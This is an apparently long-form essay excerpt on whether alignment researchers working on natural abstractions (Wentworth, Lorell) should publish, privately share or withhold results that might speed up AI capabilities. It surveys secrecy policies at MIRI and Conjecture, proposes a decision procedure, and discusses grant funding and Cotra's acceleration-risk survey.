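jimrandomh used the term "fork hazard" before Wentworth did, in the post *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards*. LessWrong's *Information hazards* page lists the post under 5 January 2023, nine months before the dialogue. It defines a fork hazard as an idea that is either false or dangerous to spread, when you don't know which, such as an untested insight about how to build a dangerous technology.

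The argument for keeping such an idea quiet is that spreading it is dangerous if it is true and at least a little harmful if it is false, because people will believe something untrue.

Wentworth called his own work a fork hazard so that he could take precautions without claiming that the theory was correct. When someone treats an idea as dangerous, other people tend to conclude that the person believes it. A reply under the post says that this has happened with ideas for building artificial general intelligence. Nearly all such ideas fail, so onlookers decided that anyone being careful with one must be too credulous.

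However, the argument is weaker for a theory of abstraction than for the design of a weapon. If the theory is true, secrecy keeps other alignment researchers from using it. Wentworth implied as much when he said that the work is most dangerous where it is most useful. If the theory is false and is published, somebody might find the mistake and save the researchers years of work, but neither possibility alone settles whether to publish.

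False ideas can also do more than mild harm. A commenter on jimrandomh's post cited the Northwest Passage, which inspired many European expeditions even though the route explorers hoped for wasn't there. Another replied that the expeditions at least produced better maps. LeJEPA is a closer example of a mistake that turned out to be useful. So a researcher can't assume that publishing a mistaken theory of abstraction would be harmless.

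### What Wentworth and Lorell have published

A year and a half before the dialogue, Wentworth was trying to get more people to work on his ideas. Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, interviewed him about how a research field gets started. Wentworth said that you need correct technical results and also results that give many other people a clear way to contribute. He was then mentoring a team that studied why trained systems tend to divide into modules. The team would propose a definition of modularity, test it on a real neural network, and try again when it failed. He was pleased with how fast this went. He also wanted people to work full-time on explaining researchers' ideas more clearly, and he told listeners to follow his own work on LessWrong.

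Wentworth and Lorell have continued to publish since the dialogue. Wentworth posts a plan or update around the end of each year, and says natural latents took up most of 2023 and 2024. The table lists the main public work next to what Wentworth had but hadn't published at the time.

| Year | Published | Unpublished at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the telephone theorem and a theorem about simple distributions, with proof sketches | |
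| 2022 | Informal arguments linking abstractions to simple distributions, and a yearly update | Two experiments, and a proof that turned out to be wrong |
| 2023 | The early translation result, in the dialogue | A more general telephone theorem |
| 2024 | More work on natural latents, and a yearly update | |
| 2025 | Versions of the natural latents mathematics with weaker and stronger redundancy, and a list of open problems | |

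The unpublished items mostly look like ordinary unfinished work. At the end of 2022, Wentworth said he had tried to calculate natural abstractions in two settings. The attempt basically failed in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells that switch on and off, but a local version worked quite well in a network that generates images. He hadn't written up either experiment, but he described the results to anyone who asked and didn't suggest they were dangerous. He also told Jenner and colleagues about the more general telephone theorem, and they sketched it in the appendix to their review.

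He did deliberately withhold something that year, though it wasn't a result about abstraction. When a reader asked how soon he expected human-level AI, he said it was probably one big advance away, comparable to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He thought this advance would be considerably harder than the transformer had been, but he wouldn't explain why, because describing the technical problems might help somebody overcome them.

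This is the clearest case of Wentworth withholding something to avoid speeding up AI, and he told readers he was doing so. He considered the list of hurdles between existing systems and much more capable ones sensitive, and a competent engineer might have used it without any theory of abstraction.

He has been more open about the hurdles facing his own theory. *The Plan* (2025) lists the problems he and Lorell most want to solve, though solving some of them would also make the theory more useful for capabilities. He also points readers to an unfinished piece about how networks store structure from their surroundings, and warns that it probably takes the wrong approach. He evidently doesn't think every early step towards a law of how networks learn is too dangerous to share.

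There is no public record of Wentworth or Lorell withholding a specific result about abstraction because it was dangerous. This is only weak evidence that they haven't, because a researcher who withheld such a result might well not mention it. In his 2025 plan, Wentworth mentions neither withholding results nor a finished product. He says the work has become very exploratory, so he may have had fewer results to publish.

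### Others who work on similar problems

Some researchers call dangerous results exfohazards, meaning information that does harm when it spreads to outsiders but doesn't harm the person who holds it. Thane Ruthenis, who works on standalone world models, suggested that people who treat alignment as a big engineering project should call them "trade secrets" instead. Some listeners find the word "exfohazard" preposterous, partly because it seems arrogant to claim that you are clever enough to discover something dangerous.

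The person he was advising didn't want to win over such people, and thought the change of wording might be manipulative. Ruthenis replied that it would give them an accurate picture in terms they already understood. He has a point, since most employees know what a trade secret is and how to protect one. But a company keeps a trade secret to profit from it before its competitors can, whereas a safety researcher might want nobody to use an exfohazard at all. The new name would also make it harder for outsiders to tell caution from commercial interest. They already have this difficulty with Anthropic, which gave both reasons for its redactions from METR's report.

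Other researchers have said little publicly about this. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has criticised work on natural abstractions. According to Jenner and colleagues, his complaint is that it misses the most important bottlenecks in alignment, which is a criticism of its usefulness and doesn't address spillover. Abram Demski's 2025 article made Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation easy for anyone to read. We can infer that Demski thought the theory was worth sharing, but not what he or Eisenstat would do with an efficient algorithm based on it. There is no good evidence about how Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning and agency, would handle a similar result.

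### What outside readers contributed

The best evidence for Habryka's side of the argument appeared seven months before the dialogue, when Jenner, Lang and Chan published the first full proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had released about 18 months earlier.

Chan proved the telephone theorem. Lang proved the theorem about simple distributions, which generalises the older Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. Lang's result is roughly that if a few numbers can summarise all the information a large, sparsely connected system contains about its unknown parameters, then most of the system's variables follow distributions from the exponential family, which are easy to work with. This family includes the bell curve and the distribution of a biased coin's flips, where the number of heads contains all the information the flips provide about the bias.

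Wentworth had already sketched both proofs in fair detail, but the reviewers still had to state exactly what each theorem assumed. In doing so, Lang made it clear that the second theorem also covers networks whose connections have no direction. Wentworth hadn't written down that case, although it follows easily from his method.

Wentworth had been hoping for this kind of help. In an earlier post about redundant information, he said he would mostly ignore the mathematical subtleties and hope that a mathematician would tidy them up later. Jenner and colleagues observed that none had. The claims in that post still had only rough proof sketches, and Wentworth told the reviewers that the sketch for the first theorem was wrong and that the theorem itself might be wrong too.

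A more serious correction concerned a proof that Wentworth announced at the end of 2022. It was meant to show that once you know a system's natural abstractions, the remaining detail follows one of the convenient distributions, which would have made the abstractions much easier to compute with. By March 2023, he had told Jenner and colleagues that the proof was wrong and that he thought there was an 80% chance the claim was false too. It isn't clear who found the mistake, but the review at least corrected the public record for anyone who had read only the announcement.

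The reviewers also separated the claims that Wentworth had proved from those he had only made plausible. No theorem showed that different learners converge on the same abstractions, which is the most important claim for alignment. The lack of experiments also worried the reviewers. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running some soon, but nearly two years after he announced the project there still hadn't been a major test.

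Wentworth presumably included this review's three authors in the "less than half a dozen" people he said had found technical problems in his work. If so, they make up at least half of that total. By his standards, the total was a poor result for years of writing. But one careful review can be more useful than hundreds of casual readers, and Wentworth couldn't have known in advance which three strangers would write it.

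One of the reviewers later became less sure that the review had been useful, because people had started to discuss natural abstractions less. The reviewer had wanted to help newcomers to AI safety, some of whom overestimated the theory's progress. Researchers can't help strangers decide whether their work deserves attention if they keep it secret. If the review persuaded a few newcomers to work on something more promising, it did some good that neither Wentworth nor Habryka had mentioned.

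As Wentworth said, public comments have often been less helpful. Replying to his 2025 plan, one reader complained that natural latents blur the difference between a particular tree and the concept of a tree. Another guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, then said the number might be closer to 1,000. The first reader may well have a point, but both comments are hard to turn into changes to a theorem and easier to dispute than a product's failure would be.

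Wentworth also claimed that he could get the benefits of writing up his work without publishing it. That looks less convincing after 2025, when somebody wrote up a proof about the weaker and stronger kinds of natural latent carefully enough to release it and still missed an invalid step.

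## Choosing between publishing, private sharing and withholding

Researchers who discover something about abstraction can publish it, withhold it, or choose something in between, such as releasing a theorem without the code, waiting a year, or showing the result only to people they trust. Unlike withholding a result, publishing it can't be reversed. The table lists six options, from most to least open.

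| Option | What it protects | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Outside checking, and safety researchers' access to the result | Anyone can use the result to build more capable AI | The result turns out to be dangerous and nobody can take it back |
| Publish theorems but not algorithms or code | Outside checking of the mathematics | Safety researchers can't test or use the method | Somebody works out the algorithm from the theorem |
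| Delay | Time to think about where the result leads | Safety researchers start later | Other people find it first |
| Share within a trusted network | Criticism from chosen people, who can also use the result | Strangers can't contribute | Somebody leaks it |
| Keep it within one team | The team's freedom to explore risky ideas | Few people can find mistakes, and recruiting is harder | The team spends years on an error |
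| Don't do the work | Everyone, from this particular result | Any benefit to safety | Somebody less careful does it instead |

### Publishing everything

Alignment researchers have debated secrecy mostly in the context of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. A theory of abstraction would help with that work and, like interpretability, could speed up AI capabilities.

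In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) favour publishing by default. They argue that alignment probably needs many people, who can't build on work they can't see. Publishing also attracts newcomers and gives researchers a reason to check their findings. In a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study*, Chan recalled that he and Hobbhahn began discussing the question partly because people worried that interpretability had led to H3, one of the new sequence models that were tested by their designers for the pattern-copying ability of induction heads. He didn't think H3 was strong evidence either way.

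The presumption in favor of publishing fails for results that help capabilities more than alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan worry most about foundational insights that could change how people design or train networks, and least about further examples of something already known. They would show risky work to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely. They also point out that publishing comes in degrees. Readers of a LessWrong post are much more likely to care about alignment than the audience at a machine-learning conference, though a popular post can reach both groups.

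Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who gave his opinion in their post, is keener on openness. He wants a large field that includes academics who are excited about capabilities, and he thinks that tracing every indirect effect of a paper is too hard and too paralysing to be worthwhile. He would still ask whether a result directly helps someone working on capabilities without improving anyone's understanding.

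A rough model by Christiano, which *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* quotes, helps to explain why ordinary safety results are usually worth publishing. Multiplying its three quantities gives the harm from speeding up capabilities as a share of the benefit to safety:

harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

A is safety researchers' share of all AI researchers, which Christiano put at 1% or 10% depending on how broadly you count. B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly, perhaps 10%. C is how many months of faster safety research it takes to make up for one month of faster capabilities, perhaps 10. With these guesses, the harm is between 1% and 10% of the benefit.

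But a single result can be far from the average. If A is 10%, the harm equals the benefit when B reaches 100%, that is, when the research helps capabilities as much as direct work on them would have. A sharper translation theorem would probably be well below that level, but a search algorithm that halved the data needed for training could easily exceed it. Christiano also expected C to rise as the rest of the world started preparing for powerful AI, so his guess of 10 may now be too low.

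The best argument against publishing everything is that interpretability may have looked harmless only because it wasn't very good. One commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post imagines a tool good enough to rewrite AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, by hand as an ordinary program. He thinks alignment needs tools of about that quality, and that they would also show people how to build stronger systems. A record of safe publications, including the uneventful record of natural latents so far, is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after a success.

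Some researchers outside alignment would welcome such improvements. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models, and calls for more methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. So some readers of a theory of abstraction would be looking for ways to use it to improve models.

### Holding back the code, or waiting

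Publishing a theorem while keeping the algorithm private works only if the theorem is of little use to engineers. Nate Soares (2018) gave two analogies in *2018 update* that help judge whether this is so. He was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for early theoretical work on alignment.

One analogy is interval arithmetic, in which you replace each number with a lower and an upper bound. The square root of "between 3.9 and 4.1" is "between 1.97 and 2.03". This guarantees a limit on your rounding errors, but it doesn't speed up any calculation. If alignment research produces results like this, Soares would distribute them as widely as possible. The other analogy is probability theory. Nobody can sort pictures of cats with probability theory alone, but people relied on it heavily when they invented machine learning.

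The translation guarantee for natural latents looks more like interval arithmetic, because it applies to two models that already make good predictions, though the definition of a natural latent might turn out to be more like probability theory. Soares's main argument for long delays is that it is very hard to predict what will follow from an insight five or ten years later.

A researcher can make a better guess about the risk of publishing a theorem by asking how much work it would take to turn it into something an engineer could run. For LeJEPA, that took about 50 lines of code, so publishing the theorem and withholding the code would have given almost no protection. The published theorems on natural latents would take much more work, though AI agents are getting better at this kind of work.

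Keeping code private also slows its improvement. Under a later post by Soares, the commenter 1a3orn argues that people who favour secrecy imagine interpretability as a few big insights, when much of it consists of tools, which get better because thousands of users complain, fix bugs and add small features. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. This is a good reason to release a search algorithm eventually, but little reason to release it as soon as it works, when a handful of testers would find most of the obvious faults.

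Delaying release gives you time to find out where a result leads, but Soares acknowledges that it also leaves other safety researchers less time to build on the result and makes it more likely that someone else will repeat the work before you release it. Steiner is more sceptical. He says in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* that hoarded secrets lose value rapidly, and he finds the strategic case for unpublished research at organisations such as MIRI and Anthropic pretty weak.

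Withholding a result slows capabilities work only until engineers have an equally good method. If that takes four months, a year's delay holds them back by at most four. Safety researchers might still wait the whole year, since a method that trains networks faster needn't reveal anything about an AI's concepts. A long delay is therefore a bad choice for most results about abstraction, because few people work on the theory, while many look for other ways to train networks faster.

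### Sharing within a trusted network

Soares later argued for a middle course in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. When researchers learn something that could significantly advance the most capable systems, he wants them to keep it within a network spanning several organisations, whose members share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities.

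He guessed in 2023 that the field wasn't yet close to such insights, and accepted that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected a field successful enough to make a real difference to come across serious capabilities improvements before it made anyone safe, and to have to start working privately before then. He also said that making direct capabilities research private matters much more.

Sharing work privately within a network brings more criticism than a single team can provide, and people at several companies could try a method on different models. Private sharing also suits an uncertain result, because you can share it with more people later.

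The idea is hard to carry out, partly because secrets get harder to keep as more people know them. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the alignment company Conjecture, gives a simple calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that they all do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The second and third rows of the table show how quickly this chance falls when people are less reliable. I added the figures for a smaller and a larger group.

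| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 10 people | 30 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |

*My Mental Model of Infohazards* draws the stronger conclusion that the only stable numbers of people who can know a secret are zero, one and everyone. That may be right over decades, but a secret can be useful without lasting that long. If a network of ten people keeps an algorithm private for a year while safety researchers learn to use it, a leak in the second year does less harm.

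Nobody in these discussions could point to a working network of this kind. James Payor thinks people overestimate the benefits of publishing interpretability work. When he had to explain, under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, how sharing could work beyond a single organisation, he said he mostly meant keeping work within one research group, for lack of better ideas. He thought a forum where authors choose their readers and the readers sign legal promises might help, but he couldn't picture it working.

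Sharing work only within a private network also limits criticism to people chosen in advance. Three outside reviewers corrected a lot in Wentworth's work, and he might not have thought to include them in such a network. Secrecy can also leave safety researchers badly informed about the rest of the field. One commenter under Steiner's post had expected systems such as AgentGPT, which run a language model in a loop to pursue a goal, but thought that many people worried about alignment had not. The commenter thought that keeping insights private could cause more surprises like this.

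### Keeping results within one team

MIRI and Conjecture both wrote rules for keeping results internal, MIRI mainly to let its researchers think more freely and Conjecture mainly to prevent leaks.

In 2018, MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results stayed inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Soares reported that many researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences for capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. At retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, they said they could explore ideas more freely. Under the policy, they no longer had to judge an idea's danger before mentioning it to a colleague.

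The best argument for secrecy in theoretical work may be that it lets researchers pursue ideas they would otherwise avoid as dangerous, which helps even if their fears are unfounded. A researcher who refuses to think about efficient ways to compute natural latents, for example, might miss the idea that would make a network's concepts readable. But the evidence consists of researchers' own reports, and the benefit they describe may have come from a few days without interruptions.

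Soares expected secrecy to have substantial downsides. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get less feedback from visitors and academics, and use up time and goodwill on keeping secrets. He wasn't very worried about slowing down outsiders, since almost nobody was using MIRI's theories. As with Wentworth's similar complaint, this lack of outside interest is a weak reason for secrecy, because publishing results that outsiders ignore also does little harm.

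In 2020, MIRI announced that the research it had been keeping private had largely failed. Exploratory research often fails, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy was to blame. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it was, because they haven't seen most of the work.

Conjecture's policy is much more detailed. Staff label each project secret, private or public. Only named people may know about a secret project, and only members of certain groups may know about a private one. Each secret or private project has a document that lists who knows what. A coordinator, initially chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to everything. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy has to justify any refusal. Conjecture dismisses people who leak on purpose, including senior managers, but treats honest mistakes leniently.

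The policy also covers information that might not look secret. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster, because that would draw attention to the technique. It warns them against bragging to romantic partners. They should prefer speech to writing, and remember that a shared document's editing history can still contain deleted text. In 2026, a researcher who asks a commercial AI model to check a proof also sends the proof to the company that runs the model.

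Under Conjecture's policy, a private project can become public only if everyone on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was considering Wentworth as one of those outsiders.

A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, objected to these rules' reliance on consensus and warned that outside advisers might take months to do something that should take days. He suggested asking the advisers to answer within a month and the coordinator to answer simple requests the same day. He also thought at least two people should know all the secrets, because a chief executive who can't discuss the whole picture with anyone will make worse decisions. Another reader noted that a secret gets harder to downgrade to private as more people learn it, because everyone who knows it has to agree.

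The rules leave the hardest question mostly to the project leader and the coordinator. Conjecture planned to write better guidelines for labelling projects after a few months of practice. Until then, its default was to make a project secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities. That default would probably cover most work on natural latents.

Conjecture hoped other organisations would adopt similar policies. It later said many had supported the idea verbally but none had publicly committed to one. There is little public evidence about how well the rules worked inside the company. One reader asked for an update after six months, but realised that the update might leak sensitive information.

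### Leaving the work undone

Steiner thinks that if a result would be bad for other people to know, you should mostly not do the research. Nanda agrees that most such research probably isn't worth doing, because you could usually find a project with a clearer benefit for alignment. Skipping the research also avoids the problems of keeping results secret.

You often learn how dangerous a result is only after you find it, and Steiner accepts that learning something surprising is a good reason not to publish. He also expects secrecy to become more common inside organisations that are close to building superintelligent AI. His advice therefore applies mainly to projects whose danger you can see from the start. For example, someone trying to find natural latents quickly in any data set should decide before starting whether they would still want the result if they couldn't publish it. Someone working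 on tighter error bounds for translation has little reason to plan for secrecy.

Sometimes you can pick a safer project instead of giving up on the subject. McKernon and Shovelain, in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, think it is much safer to work out an AI's values than its plans, because people can use what they learn about its plans to make it plan better. Symbol grounding connects an AI's internal symbols to things in the world, which is very close to what a theory of abstraction would do. They are unsure whether to pursue it, because it might help people tell an AI what they value or might remove a hard limit on what AI systems can do. One reader replied that symbol grounding looked mostly good, because a more capable system that had it might also be easier to control than a weaker one that didn't.

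Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, takes the most restrictive position. In 2024, she argued that people should share nearly all ideas about AI only with trusted alignment researchers. Because she saw no suitable private channel for this, she thought people should keep their ideas to themselves. She said anyone who found that too difficult should stop thinking about AI and do something else.

She argues that alignment researchers are in a race, so they need to succeed before other people build superintelligent AI, not as fast as possible. An idea that helps both sides equally therefore doesn't help them win, and she thinks most ideas help the other side more, because it has far more people and money and an easier problem. She doesn't accept that an idea is fine to publish because its effect is small, since a small effect can still do more harm than good.

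But helping both sides equally isn't always neutral, as the example of the two fuel tanks showed. Leo Gao, replying to Leake, also thinks she underestimates how hard it is to help capabilities at all. In his view, everyone in the field has their own theory and ignores other people's unless strong experiments support them, and the valuable part is knowing which ideas work. Another commenter said the history of deep learning is full of brilliant insights that turned out to be useless.

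Gao's reply is convincing for an untested theorem, though it gets weaker as AI agents make testing easier. It is much less convincing for an algorithm that comes with good experimental results, because the results show engineers that the idea works. Leake's rule would therefore withhold a great deal of harmless theory to block a few results that a less drastic rule could also block.

### A procedure for deciding about one result

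A reasonable procedure is to start from publication and look for specific reasons to release less. It could have six steps:

1. **Name the type of result.** Decide whether it is a translation guarantee, a search algorithm or a law of how networks learn. If it is a mixture, treat it as the most directly usable of these.
2. **Name who could use it within a year.** List real groups, and say what each would do with it and what they would still have to invent.
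3. **Ask whether safety work needs outsiders to have it.** They might need to check it, build on it, or run it on models that you can't access.
4. **Get a second opinion.** Ask people who didn't work on the result, and give them a deadline.
5. **Choose the narrowest release that still allows proper checking** and still reaches the safety researchers who need it. For a harmless theorem, that may well be full publication.
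6. **Set a date to review anything you hold back.** Write down now what would change your mind.

The second opinion should come from people likely to disagree with each other. For step 4, an abstraction researcher would do well to ask someone who trains image models, because alignment theorists may not notice that a quantity in a proof would make a good training objective.

Suppose first that a researcher improves the existing translation theorem, which assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts. The new version shows that their concepts still match when they divide it somewhat differently.

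This theorem is clearly a translation guarantee. Interpretability researchers could use it within a year to decide which concepts to expect in a network. An engineer who wanted a better model would still need a way to compute the latents, so they would have very little to test. The theorem needs human readers because a machine-checked proof would confirm that each step follows, but wouldn't reveal that a definition was too loose. Habryka's example of two carved oak trees exposed that flaw in an earlier definition. The researcher should ask the image-model trainer whether the proof contains anything worth optimising. If the trainer says no, the researcher should publish the theorem and its full proof.

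A successful theory of abstraction might speed up AI capabilities. Some proofs show that a thing exists by giving a method for building it. If a proof that latents exist included a fast method for finding them, the researcher would have a search algorithm as well as a theorem. They could then publish the theorem with a proof that uses a slower method, and decide separately whether to publish, privately share or withhold the fast one.

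Suppose a small team has a fast algorithm for finding natural latents. In tests on video, a network trained to predict the algorithm's latents learns as much from half the usual data.

Any company that trains large models could try the algorithm within days, and the research team has already shown that it works. Safety researchers also badly need it, because they could use it to list the concepts inside a network. But many of the researchers with access to the most capable models work at those same companies, so sharing the algorithm with a company's safety team means relying on that team to keep it from their colleagues.

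The usual argument for publishing is weaker here. A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post asked whether people would publish a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network. Someone who generally favours publishing replied that the case was unclear, because the main reason to publish interpretability research is to speed up more of it, and such a tool would nearly complete that research. A search algorithm wouldn't complete it but would remove one of the biggest obstacles, so the team would depend less on outside ideas and more on careful testers.

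Others can do much of the checking without seeing the algorithm. A colleague could train a small network on data with hidden variables that only the colleague knows, then send the team the network and see whether they can use the algorithm to identify those variables. If the algorithm passes several such tests, the team could give the code to a few safety researchers outside the big companies, who would promise in writing not to use it for training models.

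The team should then review the decision every three months or so. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* lists monitoring whether others are about to make the same discovery as one possible response to a hazardous result. If someone publishes a method that saves as much data, keeping the algorithm secret no longer does much to slow capabilities, and the team should release it so that everyone working on safety can use it. The team should also consider a wider release if the testers show that they can use the algorithm to find out what an AI is aiming at. If neither happens, the team should keep it private until the next review.

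### Common mistakes

Newcomers tend to overrate the danger of their own work. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* is an example. It argued that researchers should assess their ideas against several possible harms before publishing, and should show any doubtful ones to someone more experienced. Nanda objected that beginners already worry far too much about this, and that the worry makes them more likely to leave the field. He added that many people find it stressful even to ask a senior researcher for permission.

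The author replied that a mistake could be irreversible. The response was that nearly every comment on the internet is irreversible too, so you also have to argue that the harm would be large. The author later added a note endorsing Nanda's position, saying that they had been too new to judge how dangerous research could be, and that their determination never to help capabilities even slightly had held back their own progress.

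Even people who worry a lot about spillovers seem to agree. One commenter, who fears that alignment research has done major harm by speeding up capabilities, was mostly concerned about longtime researchers who have made real progress on the big questions. So beginners can skip the six steps for a first project, unless an experienced researcher tells them they have found something important.

Letting one person release a result that several people know about is a more serious mistake. Suppose five people know of a dangerous result, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If any of them can publish it, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates that risk, but if the result is safe and each person has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 67% chance that somebody will block it. With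 a majority vote, the chance of a wrong decision is about 6%, whether the result is dangerous or safe.

The real chance would be higher, because people who work closely together tend to make the same mistakes. Still, this is a good reason to prefer a majority vote to letting one enthusiast or one objector decide.

Researchers can also give a secret away by refusing to talk. If a group that has always explained its work suddenly declines to discuss one project, outsiders may guess that the project succeeded. Conjecture told its staff to avoid implying that they had dangerous information and to talk about other work instead. If anyone asked directly, staff were to be honest that they were following a secrecy policy. One reader suggested preparing approved statements, so that people don't have to work out during a conversation how much an answer would reveal. Withdrawing published work is worse,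 because it shows people exactly where to look.

A group that keeps most of its work private by default, as MIRI did from 2018, reveals much less when it refuses to discuss a particular project. MIRI adopted this policy after years of publishing its research, so Wentworth and Lorell could too, but switching just after they found a fast algorithm would look suspicious. They could instead keep publishing their ordinary results while they decided what to do with the algorithm.

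## Deciding whether to fund the research

A funder has less control over research than the people who do it, and usually hears about results later. But a funder can decide whether to pay for the work, how much to spend, which part to support and what to ask for in return. The risk that other people will use a theory of abstraction to build more capable AI could change any one of these decisions without changing the rest.

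Whether to fund the work at all depends on four quantities. Let V be the good you would expect from a project if nobody could use it to speed up capabilities, S the harm you expect from people who do, C the cost in dollars, and b the good that each dollar would do in the best alternative project. The project is worth funding if

(V − S)/C > b

Spillover changes the funding decision only if V/C is above b and (V − S)/C is below it. Suppose the invented research programme from the earlier calculation costs $5 million. Without any acceleration, it would add 0.24 points to the probability of a good outcome, or 0.048 points per million dollars. Subtracting the harm from acceleration leaves 0.03 points, or 0.006 per million. If other safety projects add 0.01 points per million, a funder should refuse the grant, even though the research still does slightly more good than harm and would be nearly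 five times better than the alternatives without acceleration. If the researchers agree to withhold partial results as a term of the grant, the net gain rises to 0.09 points, or 0.018 per million, and the funder should make the grant.

### The field and its funding

The 2025 *Shallow Review* of AI safety research estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on natural abstractions, and names Wentworth, Lorell, Eisenstat and Paul Colognese. The field's boundary is vague, and the review's list of outputs also includes *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a machine-learning paper whose similarity measure REPA's designers used. Funding everything on that list would therefore mean paying for some work that is much closer to improving capabilities than the theorems are.

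In 2021, Wentworth received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and new projects. Much larger sums came in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The amounts below come from the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

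| Year | Funder | Researcher | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | Wentworth | $35,000 | Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Wentworth | $258,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Lorell | $230,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 | General support |

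Four of the six fund managers gave the 2021 application the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score and one didn't score it. The fund praised the quality of Wentworth's earlier work and its influence on other safety researchers.

There is no clear public record of what happened to the application that Habryka was assessing for the same fund in 2023. His dialogue with Wentworth ends before he reaches a decision. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of who funds the field, notes that the Long-Term Future Fund hasn't published a payout report in a long time.

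The three grants from 2025 total $1.08 million, about 3% of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year. Twelve recommenders estimated how much good extra money would do for each applicant, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each recommender. Soares and Mowshowitz, who have both commented on secrecy in alignment research, were among the twelve. The published figures don't show who backed which applicant, so we can't tell whether anyone gave the theorists lower estimates because of spillover to capabilities.

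The three theory grants are small by the standards of AI safety funding. The *Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. The three grants total about a quarter of 1% of that.

### A survey on whether a grant programme would speed up AI

In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was unusually open about how it weighed a risk of this kind. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, wanted to pay researchers to measure what language models could do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI closer, because a good test might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help engineers compare designs. But she thought the benefits were larger, because good measurements would convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and would let society tie precautions to what AI systems could actually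 do.

Cotra was worried about the unilateralist's curse, the danger that whoever is most optimistic about a risky project goes ahead when most informed people would have stopped it. She explains in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023; an RFP is a request for proposals) that she therefore emailed 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, staff of AI companies, policy specialists and people from MIRI, and 30 people replied.

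Her main question was whether the programme would do good or harm, leaving aside other uses for the money. Eleven people answered "positive", 14 "lean positive", four "no idea", one "lean negative" and none "negative". Their first reactions had been more mixed, with 16 liking the idea immediately and 11 feeling torn.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, a majority of 25 out of 47 would still have been in favour. That majority depends more on whom Cotra asked and how she asked them. She chose the recipients, her email began by saying that she wanted to launch the programme, and some recipients might have hoped for money from her employer one day.

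Soares answered "no idea", mostly because he doubted the benefits. He thought there was a good chance the measurements would miss the real issues and give people a false sense of security. Even accurate measurements might not help much, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities arrived. He would have preferred work on hard limits for the current kind of AI and on alternatives to it. In the formula's terms, he was saying V might be so small that even a modest S would matter.

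Habryka leaned positive, but only if the money didn't pay for much research on making advanced models act more independently. He thought a $5 million training run that taught language models to play many games would be bad, but that runs under about $1 million were probably good overall. He was less sure that interpretability research in general was worth its cost, or even that it did more good than harm, though he guessed that it did. About a month later, he was talking to Wentworth about funding a theory that Wentworth hopes will help with interpretability.

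Open Philanthropy went ahead with funding on 10 November 2023, when Cotra (2023) announced two calls for proposals, one for tests of language-model agents and one for studies of the wider effects of language models. Projects to build more capable agents were out of scope. But Nonlinear, which publishes forum posts as podcasts, later carried a complaint that the programme had paid for agents anyway. It cited a grantee whose flagship project was OpenDevin, an open-source system that writes software by itself. The complaint also quoted Max Nadeau, who had presented the calls, as expecting most of the effort to go into measurement. He had acknowledged that people who build a test often do some work on a capable agent to take it.

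A funder of abstraction research would have the same difficulty, because the only way to find out whether a search algorithm for natural latents works is to build one, and if it works, engineers can use it. So a funder who excludes work on better training methods can still receive an algorithm that improves training.

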